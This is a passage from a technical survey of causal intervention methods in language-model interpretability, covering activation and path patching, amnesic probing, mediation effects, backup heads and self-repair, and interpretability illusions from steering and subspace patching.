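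Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, putting a state from the corrupted run into the clean one. This tests whether the change breaks the behaviour, whereas the example tested whether it restores it, and the two results can differ. Barez and colleagues point out that the recovered share can exceed 100 per cent or fall below zero, and that it becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close. If the clean score is 3 and the corrupted score is 2.9, an increase of 0.1 counts as complete recovery.

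### Single paths and gradient estimates

Patching a head's output changes what every later component receives. Path patching changes what only one of them receives. Since the residual stream is a sum, the researcher can subtract the output $o_i$ of component $i$ from the input of component $j$ and add the replacement:

$$h^{(j)}_{\text{in}} = h - o_i + \tilde o_i$$

All other components still receive $h$. If the output changes, the direct connection from $i$ to $j$ affects it separately from any other route from $i$ to the output.

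Testing every connection this way is expensive. A model with 100 components has up to 4,950 pairs of an earlier and a later one, and each exact test requires another run of the model. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient, which is the rate at which the measure changes as each transmitted value changes slightly:

$$e_{ij} \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_{ij}} \cdot (\tilde h_{ij} - h_{ij})$$

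Here $h_{ij}$ is what component $i$ sends to component $j$. According to Barez and colleagues, this requires two ordinary runs and one backward pass (the computation that produces gradients), regardless of the number of connections.

The gradient estimate assumes that the measure changes at a constant rate between the old value and the new one. If the output is max(0, $h$) and the patch moves $h$ from −1 to 4, the gradient at −1 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0, but the real effect is 4. Gradient estimates are therefore useful for finding candidates, which researchers can then test with actual patches.

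### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether properties that probes can decode affect a model's output. They studied BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides of them. For each of six linguistic properties, they trained a probe, used iterative nullspace projection to remove the property from the final activations, and passed the edited activations to the step that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of directions, chosen at random. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 per cent of the words correctly. This figure is high because the input in this experiment included the word to be predicted.

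| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

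Removing grammatical relation, the property with the lowest probe accuracy, had the largest effect on word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was below 0.1 in size, where 1 is perfect agreement. Six properties are too few to show that the relation is weak in general, and the probe accuracies are hard to compare because guessing the most common label scores 86 per cent for named entities but only 11 per cent for grammatical relations. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because a probe decoded them far more accurately than the 59 per cent that guessing would give, yet removing them did not harm word prediction.

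BERT may still use phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suggest that it may process them in earlier layers. An ablation may also have no effect because the model has other copies of the information or backup components that compensate for the loss.

The large effects also need careful interpretation, because removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations destroys nearly everything in them. Removing random directions was almost as damaging. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing grammatical relations and removing random directions both reduced accuracy to 4.7 per cent. As a further control, they gave the correct labels back to the edited model and retrained its last step. In the experiment with visible words, this restored accuracy to at least 92.7 per cent for five of the properties but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical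 relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the tests for grammatical relations and the two part-of-speech sets. With the original removal method, removing random directions now did more damage than removing the chosen ones in two of the three cases. They also tried two methods that change the activations less. Mean projection removes one direction per label, found by subtracting the average activation for all other labels from the average for that label. LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while removing all information that a linear classifier could use.

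For the fine part-of-speech tags, both methods removed 45 directions instead of 765. Word accuracy fell from 94.1 per cent to 65.4 with mean projection and to 71.0 with LEACE, while removing 45 random directions left it at about 94. The new experiment therefore supports the original conclusion that BERT's word predictions depend on part-of-speech information, but the drop was 23 to 29 points instead of 82. Removing the coarse tags by mean projection lowered accuracy by 68 points on determiners such as "the" and by 5 on nouns, and did not change it on verbs.

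*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses this kind of test. The model reads about objects that people put into boxes or take out of them. The researchers trained probes to detect whether an object had been removed, then projected out the probes' directions one layer at a time. They counted the edit as successful if the model again listed the removed object among the box's contents and still listed the others. Of the signals they could decode, only a "remove" tag at the object's own token was causally effective.

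### How completely and selectively an edit changes a concept

An edit's effect on the output is hard to interpret if the edit left much of the target property in place or changed other properties too. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems in BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". They edited BERT's representation of the subject's number (singular or plural) and used separately trained probes to check what had changed.

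They define completeness by comparing the probe's probabilities after the edit, $\hat P$, with the ones a perfect edit would produce, $P^*$:

$$C_{\text{switch}} = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*) \qquad\quad C_{\text{remove}} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P, P^*)$$

The distance $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and $k$ is the number of values the property can have. If an edit should switch a subject to plural and the probe then gives plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If an edit should remove number altogether, the target is 0.5 for each value, and completeness for the same probe output is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probe's probabilities for the other noun's number, as a share of the largest possible change. This is a different measure from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. Reliability is the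 harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low.

In BERT's final layer, the best settings of four methods gave these results:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (switches the value) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Fast gradient edit (switches the value) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Iterative nullspace projection (removes it) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
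| RLACE (removes it with few directions) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as iterative nullspace projection but moves the activation across their boundaries instead of onto them. Gradient edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, but no method was reliable in every layer. Stronger edits changed the target property more completely but preserved other properties less well. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) also predicts this trade-off for more powerful methods. More reliable edits generally had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb.

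The low completeness of the removal methods may partly reflect the test. An English subject is either singular or plural, so the probes were never trained on activations without number, and Canby and colleagues suggest that this made them unreliable on such activations. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did find that linear classifiers performed close to chance on activations with part-of-speech information removed. But switching a value instead of removing it has the advantage that a real sentence corresponds to the intended result.

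*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. Results from one model or task often did not carry over to another. AlterRep's reliability on agreement sentences from Wikipedia was 0.77 in Llama and 0.49 in Pythia. In Llama, the reliability of the fast gradient edit ranged from 0.10 to 1.00 across grammatical tasks.

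Their own method chooses the edit without a probe, by moving the activation in whatever direction most increases the logit of the desired word relative to the original one. It reached 0.87 in Llama and 0.89 in Pythia on the Wikipedia sentences. The method works well for changing an output, but it is a poor test of whether the model uses grammatical number, because an edit designed to raise the logit of "are" relative to "is" will do so whether or not the model normally chooses between them by the number of the subject.

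### What a clean result supports

A clean result supports only the claim that a specific edit, at a specific place in one model, changed a specific measure by a given amount on the prompts tested. In the patching example, copying one head's clean output into the run on the corrupted prompt raised Mary's logit relative to John's from −1 to 2. The claim that the head identifies who receives the drink would go well beyond that result. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* similarly limits its causal claims to interventions within one fixed model and to the data on which it evaluated them.

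Even the narrow statement is of little use without basic controls, which means comparing the edit with edits of equal size in random directions, checking outputs that should not change, trying a range of strengths, and testing on prompts that were not used to choose the edit.

Comparing an edit with random directions shows how much of its effect comes from disturbing the model at all. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compares each edit with a random vector of the same length, applied at the same layers and with the same strength, and averages over five sets of random vectors. A direction that is nothing special has a 1 in 20 chance of having a larger effect than all of 19 random ones. This test is still fairly easy to pass, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction the model uses. A direction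 found in the same way for an unrelated concept is a harder comparison.

Measuring an edit's effect on unrelated outputs shows whether the edit is specific. The same study applied edits meant to turn one concept into another to inputs about a third concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, its main method had an intended effect of 0.56 and made 21 per cent of previously correct answers about the third concept wrong. A simpler method made only 6 per cent wrong, but its intended effect was 0.16, so side effects are best compared at equal intended effects. Barez and colleagues propose dividing the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on all behaviours tested. An effect of 3 on the target and 0.5 on each of four other behaviours gives a score of 0.6. With twenty such others, the score is 0.23, so it is hard to interpret without the list of behaviours tested.

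Testing an edit at several strengths shows whether the effect grows with the size of the edit, and at what strength the model's other abilities begin to suffer. Subtracting a direction should usually have the opposite effect to adding it. If both make a model refuse less, for example, the edit may be disrupting the computation that leads to refusal.

Researchers should measure the final effect on held-out prompts, which they did not use to find the direction or to choose the layer and strength. Testing 10 strengths at each of 32 layers gives 320 edits, and the best of them will usually look better on the prompts used to select it than on new ones.

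## Necessary, sufficient and mediating states

An intervention can show that a state makes a difference, but not by itself what kind of difference. Take a behaviour that a model shows on a clean prompt $x$ but not on a corrupted prompt $x'$, such as refusing a harmful request and answering a harmless one. A state $h$ can then have four roles:

- It is *necessary* if replacing $h(x)$ with some chosen value makes the behaviour disappear from the run on $x$.
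- It is *sufficient* if putting $h(x)$ into the run on $x'$ makes the behaviour appear there.
- It *mediates* the effect of the prompt if $h$ differs between the two prompts and this difference changes the output.
- It *merely modulates* the behaviour if changing $h$ makes the behaviour stronger or weaker, but $h$ neither carries the difference between the prompts nor, within its usual range, turns the behaviour on or off.

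Suppose a model refuses whenever the score $4h + m$ is above 3. The state $h$ is 1 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a harmless one, while $m$ is 1 on both and stays between 0 and 2 in ordinary use. The scores are then 5 and 1, so the model refuses only the harmful prompt. Swapping $h$ between the prompts reverses both outcomes, so $h$ is necessary, sufficient and a mediator. Moving $m$ between 0 and 2 changes the scores but not the outcomes, so $m$ only modulates refusal. But raising $m$ to 4 makes the model refuse the harmless prompt. A state's role therefore depends on the prompts and on the values the researcher inserts.

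### Total, direct and indirect effects

Mediation comes in degrees, which researchers measure by splitting up an effect. Let a cause $A$ change from $a$ to $a'$, let $H(a)$ be the value that the mediator takes when $A = a$, and let $Y$ be the output measure:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(a', H(a')) - Y(a, H(a))\\
\text{direct effect} &= Y(a', H(a)) - Y(a, H(a))\\
\text{indirect effect} &= Y(a, H(a')) - Y(a, H(a))
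\end{aligned}$$

The total effect includes every consequence of changing the cause. To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes the cause but holds the mediator at its old value. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher gives the mediator its new value but leaves the cause alone. For example, suppose the cause $A$ affects the outcome $Y$ both directly and through the mediator $H$, with $Y = 2A + 3H$ and $H = A$. If $A$ goes from 0 to 1, the total effect is 5, the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is 3.

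Activation patching measures the prompt's indirect effect, with the patched component as the mediator. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) uses the same definitions, but with a layer's output as the cause and everything after that layer as the mediator. Ablating the layer measures its total effect. The layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logits through the residual stream while all other components keep their original outputs.

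The direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total. If $Y = A \times H$ and $H = A$, moving $A$ from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both 0, because $Y$ stays at 0 unless both $A$ and $H$ change. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that the indirect effect measured by patching also contains interactions of this kind. Patching can therefore make a component seem irrelevant, or more important than it is, when its importance depends on the state of other components.

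### OR, AND and a silent backup

This can happen with just two states, $A$ and $B$. Both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the behaviour occurs when the output is 1.

| A | B | A OR B | A AND B | How to get this combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Clean run, unedited |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Remove A from the clean run, or restore B in the corrupted run |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Remove B from the clean run, or restore A in the corrupted run |
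| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Corrupted run, unedited |

Under OR, each state is sufficient and neither is necessary. Removing either one from the clean run leaves the output at 1, and restoring either one in the corrupted run raises it from 0 to 1. Under AND, both states are necessary and neither is sufficient alone, so the output falls to 0 if either is removed from the clean run and stays at 0 if only one is restored in the corrupted run.

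With two components, patching into the clean run and patching into the corrupted run produce the same two combinations, each with one component clean and the other corrupted. The two methods find different components because the researcher compares the result with the clean run in one case and the corrupted run in the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that patching corrupted values into a clean run finds both inputs of an AND, while patching clean values into a corrupted run finds both inputs of an OR.

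A network can build an OR very easily. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives the formula

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A - B)$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. None of the three automated search methods tested in that work found both inputs. A search that removes components one at a time, for example, can discard $A$ because its removal changes nothing. Removing $B$ then breaks the behaviour, so the search keeps $B$. If it had started with $B$, it would have kept $A$ instead.

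Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, patch into both the clean run and the corrupted run. They classify a connection as part of an AND if only patching into the clean run finds it, and as part of an OR if only patching into the corrupted run does. Connections found both ways are additive, meaning each contributes its own share. The two searches need comparable thresholds, or some additive connections will be misclassified. In the circuits they extracted, ORs typically joined several backup paths for the same function, and ANDs joined functions that were all needed.

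Patching in both directions still fails for a backup that stays silent while the main component works. Let $u$ be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and let

$$A = u, \qquad B = u \text{ AND NOT } A, \qquad Y = A \text{ OR } B$$

In the clean run, $A$ is 1 and $B$ is 0. If a researcher removes $A$, $B$ switches on and the behaviour continues. Removing $B$ has no effect because it is already 0, and restoring its clean value in the corrupted run has no effect because that value is also 0. These tests therefore can't distinguish $B$ from a component that is irrelevant to the behaviour. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single ablation in the intact model can always distinguish a backup like $B$ from an irrelevant component. A researcher can find $B$ by removing $A$ first and then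 testing $B$, or by forcing $B$ to 1.

### Causes that single interventions miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that cases like these bias interpretability research in a predictable direction. He starts from a standard example in philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. The bottle would have shattered even if only one of them had thrown. If we test each throw by whether the bottle would have shattered without it, we therefore find no cause. Schaffer, in *Overdetermining Causes*, defends the view that each throw is a cause on its own and not just part of a joint one. If Schaffer is right, the test wrongly rules out both throws as causes.

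Most causal experiments on language models apply this test, changing one component and checking whether the output changes. They will miss components that are each sufficient on their own. Mueller expects many such components, because researchers can remove large parts of trained networks with little loss of performance. These omissions could matter even if they keep the search manageable, since Mueller argues that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the experiments would miss particular kinds of feature.

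A better objection is that effects in networks are a matter of degree. Two components that each add 1 to a logit are both easy to find, because removing either lowers it by 1. Mueller accepts that contributions are often additive, and concedes that nobody had yet shown two simultaneously active, individually sufficient causes in a large language model. Backups that take over from a disabled component were already known, however. The problem can also arise without perfect redundancy. If two components push a later one close to its maximum, removing either has only a small effect, and researchers usually drop components whose effects fall below some threshold.

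Mueller's remedies are to switch on inactive components as well as switching off active ones, to intervene on sets of components, and to use more varied prompts. Two components that always act together on questions about countries may act separately on other questions. Testing every set is impossible, since even a model with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs of heads and $2^{144}$ sets, so he suggests building sets greedily, one component at a time.

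Mueller also warns that an effect may not carry through a chain of causes. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, which makes her duck, and ducking saves her life. The boulder did not save her life, because she would have lived without it. Similarly, one component can strongly affect a second, and the second can strongly affect the output, while the first has no overall effect on the output. So two well-tested links do not establish that the whole chain mediates anything. Conversely, a search that keeps only components that affect the output can miss steps that produce an important state.

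### How GPT-2 small picks a name

The best-known backup in a real model is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model prompts like the earlier "John and Mary reached the shop, and John handed a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 examples, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

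Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads that finds the name occurring twice and outputs the other one. Some heads detect the repetition. Others, the S-inhibition heads, pass this information to the last position, where it steers three "name mover" heads away from the repeated name. The name movers copy the name they attend to into the output. They affect the logits directly, while the S-inhibition heads affect them mainly through the name movers. When Wang and colleagues patched only the connection from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the repeated name, "John", and less to the other name, "Mary".

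To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference, so its 26 heads are nearly sufficient when the MLPs are left intact. But when they disabled all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads wrote the name instead. They selected the eight of these heads with the largest direct effects and called them backup name movers.

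Wang and colleagues then tested whether removing more heads would affect the circuit and the full model in the same way. It did for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, almost as much as the original logit difference of 3.56. So even with the backups included, the circuit is missing something the full model can use when heads are removed.

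Gong and colleagues repeated the basic experiment and found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The backups were already contributing before the name movers were removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024) likewise report, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, that on more general text the backup heads sometimes copy names even in the undamaged model.

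### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads in the small model they studied came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found a similar effect in a larger model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-weight version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport a baseball player played, and compared the layer's total effect on the top answer's logit with its direct effect.

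For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more, which is called the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less when the attention layer that supported the answer was ablated. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

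Rushing and Nanda extended this to single attention heads and ordinary text, in several model families. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction. Repair was incomplete on average over general text, so ablations still gave some indication of which heads matter.

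Much of this "repair" happens without any component taking over the lost function. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and by the definition 0.7 has been repaired. Rushing and Nanda found individual neurons that behave this way. They also attribute perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair to the final rescaling of the residual stream, which enlarges the remaining contributions when an ablation makes the stream smaller.

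These studies, from 2022 to 2024, used models that are now old. More recent experiments confirm that later components offset earlier ones, but they favour the second explanation over the idea that dormant backup components become active. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even without ablation. They did not find this in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so the details of findings about GPT-2 may not apply to other models.

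Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested the point directly in four models from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the answer. The researchers reduced these neurons' signal in steps and measured how much other, later directions contributed to the right answer. With $\lambda = 1$ for the normal signal, 0 for none and −1 for a reversed one, the contribution followed a straight line:

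$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A direction with an own contribution of 1 and a slope $\gamma$ of −3 contributes −2 in a normal run and 1 after the signal is removed. In an ablation study, it would seem to compensate for the damage, even though its response to the signal had not changed. A reserve that switches on only after damage would have a flat response followed by a jump. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. The lines also predicted contributions at intermediate doses left out of the fit, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91. But this was a single task, and the directions were chosen because they promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so other behaviours may still have such reserves.

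Self-repair may also shrink as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that support the correct name in Pythia models of six sizes, and compared the models where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits directly. The model with 410 million weights made up for slightly more than the full loss (0.55). The model with 12 billion made up for only about 0.12, so 0.38 of the loss reached the output. This is partly because the smaller model has stronger heads that suppress the predicted name, and they suppress it less when the name has less support. A second model family showed the same trend. If the trend holds for other tasks, single ablations would underestimate a component's contribution less in large models, but so far the evidence concerns one simple task.

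### When an ablation changes nothing

A component can contribute to a behaviour even if ablating it has little effect. Disabling all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small reduced the logit difference by 5 per cent, yet in the undamaged model these heads do the most to write the name. The ablation shows that the model can produce the behaviour without them on these prompts. That is useful to someone who wants to shrink the model, but it also means that removing one component may not be enough to disable a dangerous behaviour.

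Ablating a component may have little effect even when the component has a role. Another component may also be sufficient, a backup may take over, or a later component that counteracted the first may do so less. The replacement value may also be close to the original, or the prompts may not call on the component. Measuring the direct effect helps with some of these cases, as does restoring the component in a corrupted run. To find backups, Gong and colleagues propose removing the known components first and ranking the others by how much their own ablation effects grow. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, this method scored 0.94 at identifying the eight backup name movers, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. In tests on other mechanisms, the ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only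 0.12.

### When an ablation breaks the behaviour

If a behavior fails when a component is removed, that doesn't show that the component computes the behavior either. In an extreme case, setting the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits to zero stops a model from refusing, but the matrix doesn't compute refusal, since the model also stops rhyming, adding and writing French. In a less obvious case, Wang and colleagues disabled the MLPs in GPT-2 small one at a time, and the model still did well at choosing names except when they disabled the first MLP. This is probably because much of the computation in the 11 later layers depends on that MLP's output.

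The behaviour has the logical form $E$ AND $A$, where $E$ is 1 on every prompt and $A$ depends on the request. Setting $E$ to zero removes the behaviour, so $E$ is necessary. Copying $E$ from the clean run into the corrupted one changes nothing, because $E$ has the same value in both. $E$ is therefore neither sufficient nor a mediator, and it cannot explain why the model behaves differently on the two prompts.

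However, patching an early component can change the output even when that component does none of the task's computation. The token vectors at the bottom of the network carry the entire difference between any two prompts, so swapping all of them swaps the outputs completely, for every behaviour, even though the model has computed nothing at that point. A mediator may only pass along information that later layers turn into a decision.

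Checking unrelated behaviour reveals components of the first kind, which everything depends on. Gong and colleagues ran this check on sets of heads that various methods had proposed as backups. They removed each set together with the name movers and measured how far the model's predictions shifted on unrelated text, where 0 means no change. The shift was 0.09 for the documented backups, 0.14 for the heads their own method chose, and 0.47 for the heads a gradient-based method chose. A good part of the damage from removing that last set was therefore unrelated to choosing names.

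## When a successful intervention misleads

Even if changing a quantity inside a model produces a behaviour, that quantity may not be what produces the behaviour in ordinary use. In the earlier refusal example with the score $4h + m$, raising $m$ to 4 made the model refuse a harmless prompt, although $m$ never gets that high in ordinary use.

Researchers often reason that steering along a direction for X produces behaviour Y, so X is why the model does Y. Written out, the argument has more steps:

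1. Adding the direction for X makes the model do Y more often.
2. The edited activations are ones the model could have in ordinary use.
3. The edit reaches the output by the route that ordinary changes in X take.
4. The edit works because it changes X, and not because of something else it changes.
5. When the model does Y without any edit, X is present and makes the difference.
6. So X is why the model does Y.

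A successful steering experiment directly supports only the first premise, and often only as an average over prompts. Any of the later premises can still be false.

### Waking a silent pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe edits that give the expected output by a route the model does not normally use. The problem arises when researchers patch a single direction $v$ of length 1, copying how far the activation extends along it from run A into run B and leaving the rest of B's activation alone:

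$$\tilde h_B = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v$$

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 on some prompts and −1 on others, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second, but it is 0 on every prompt. Run A has the activation (1, 0) and run B has (−1, 0). Their components along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$. A patch that replaces run B's component with run A's adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$ to run B's activation, giving (0, 1). The later layers respond because the second coordinate is now 1, a value it never has without the patch.

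Patching either coordinate alone changes nothing, because no layer reads the first and the second is 0 in both runs. Even replacing B's whole activation with A's changes nothing. The diagonal patch works only because it turns variation in the first coordinate into a change in the second. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, since a researcher who tried only the diagonal would conclude that the model uses the information along it.

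Distributed alignment search (DAS) is likely to find such directions, because it uses gradient descent to look for any direction along which patching produces the desired output. Makelov and colleagues ran it on the name-choosing task in GPT-2 small, at an MLP between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Earlier work had found this MLP unimportant. Its final matrix compresses 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on its output. The researchers measured how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each patch removed. If a patch removes more than 100 per cent, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

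| What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction the next matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after the same layer | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly favoured the right name, but replacing only one direction in it removed nearly half of the logit difference. A useful check is therefore to compare a direction's effect with that of the whole state containing it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that replacing the learned direction in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine, also had a larger effect than replacing the whole stream. Training a direction to produce an effect can exaggerate a real effect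 as well as create a spurious one.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that this geometry is common but reject the word "illusion". They argue that nothing confines natural variation in activations to directions that affect the next layer, so a direction the model really uses will often include a component that has no effect on that layer.

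A toy network from the original paper illustrates the point. It turns its input $x$ into three hidden units $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. Suppose we patch values from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. Patching the third unit gives hidden values of (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the diagonal of the first two units instead gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5.

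Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the part that has no effect on the output of the next weights and checking whether the direction's effect remains. Wu and colleagues apply this test to the third unit, which is clearly the right answer here. The rest of the direction raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20 per cent of the original effect, so the test would wrongly reject that unit.

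The 20 per cent figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at less than length 1. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again, but rescaling the misleading diagonal also gives 5. So the test cannot pick out the right direction in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the toy case, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles.

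The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. Wu and colleagues note that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers, and conclude that the search found no structure there. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference, because several components contribute to the choice of name and three shifts of this size would change the answer. They also report the illusion for factual recall, where they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the one answer it was trained on.

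The objection to the test does not affect the comparison between 46.7 and −8 per cent, which does not require a division into read and unread parts. The learned direction has an effect that swapping the MLP's natural states does not have. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper, so the existence of the phenomenon is hardly in dispute. How often it misleads researchers in practice is still an open question.

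### Activations the model never has

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that many edits create activations outside the range the model produces without intervention. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. An edit that combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Swapping coordinates in this way can produce points outside almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

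Grant and colleagues measure this divergence as the straight-line distance between each natural activation and its edited version, and as the earth mover's distance, which is the least movement needed to turn the cloud of natural activations into the cloud of edited ones. Their baseline is the distance between natural activations. Edits that add a difference of averages, edits that substitute a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patches along DAS directions all produced more divergence than this baseline. Some published experiments make much larger edits, multiplying a feature's strength by up to 15.

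Divergence does no harm to many claims if later layers cannot respond to it. If the next weight matrix $W$ ignores a change $\delta$, so that $W\delta = 0$, then

$$W(h + \delta) = Wh$$

and the rest of the run is the same as before. Similarly, if later layers read only the sign of a value, moving it from 2 to 5 may create a combination that never occurs naturally but will not change the output. Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim. A change that later layers cancel does not affect a claim about the output, but it may invalidate a claim about the layers in between.

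An edit is harmful when it activates a pathway that is inactive in ordinary use. In an example from Grant and colleagues, class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). A later unit computes $\max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, which is 0 for all four. The average of A minus the average of B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first class-B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit to 0.5. The network then answers "A", but only because of a unit that is inactive for every real member of A. Nobody trained this direction for its effect, so ordinary steering can also activate hidden pathways.

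An edit can look harmless on the prompts tested and still change how the model responds in another context. Ruling this out would require testing every context.

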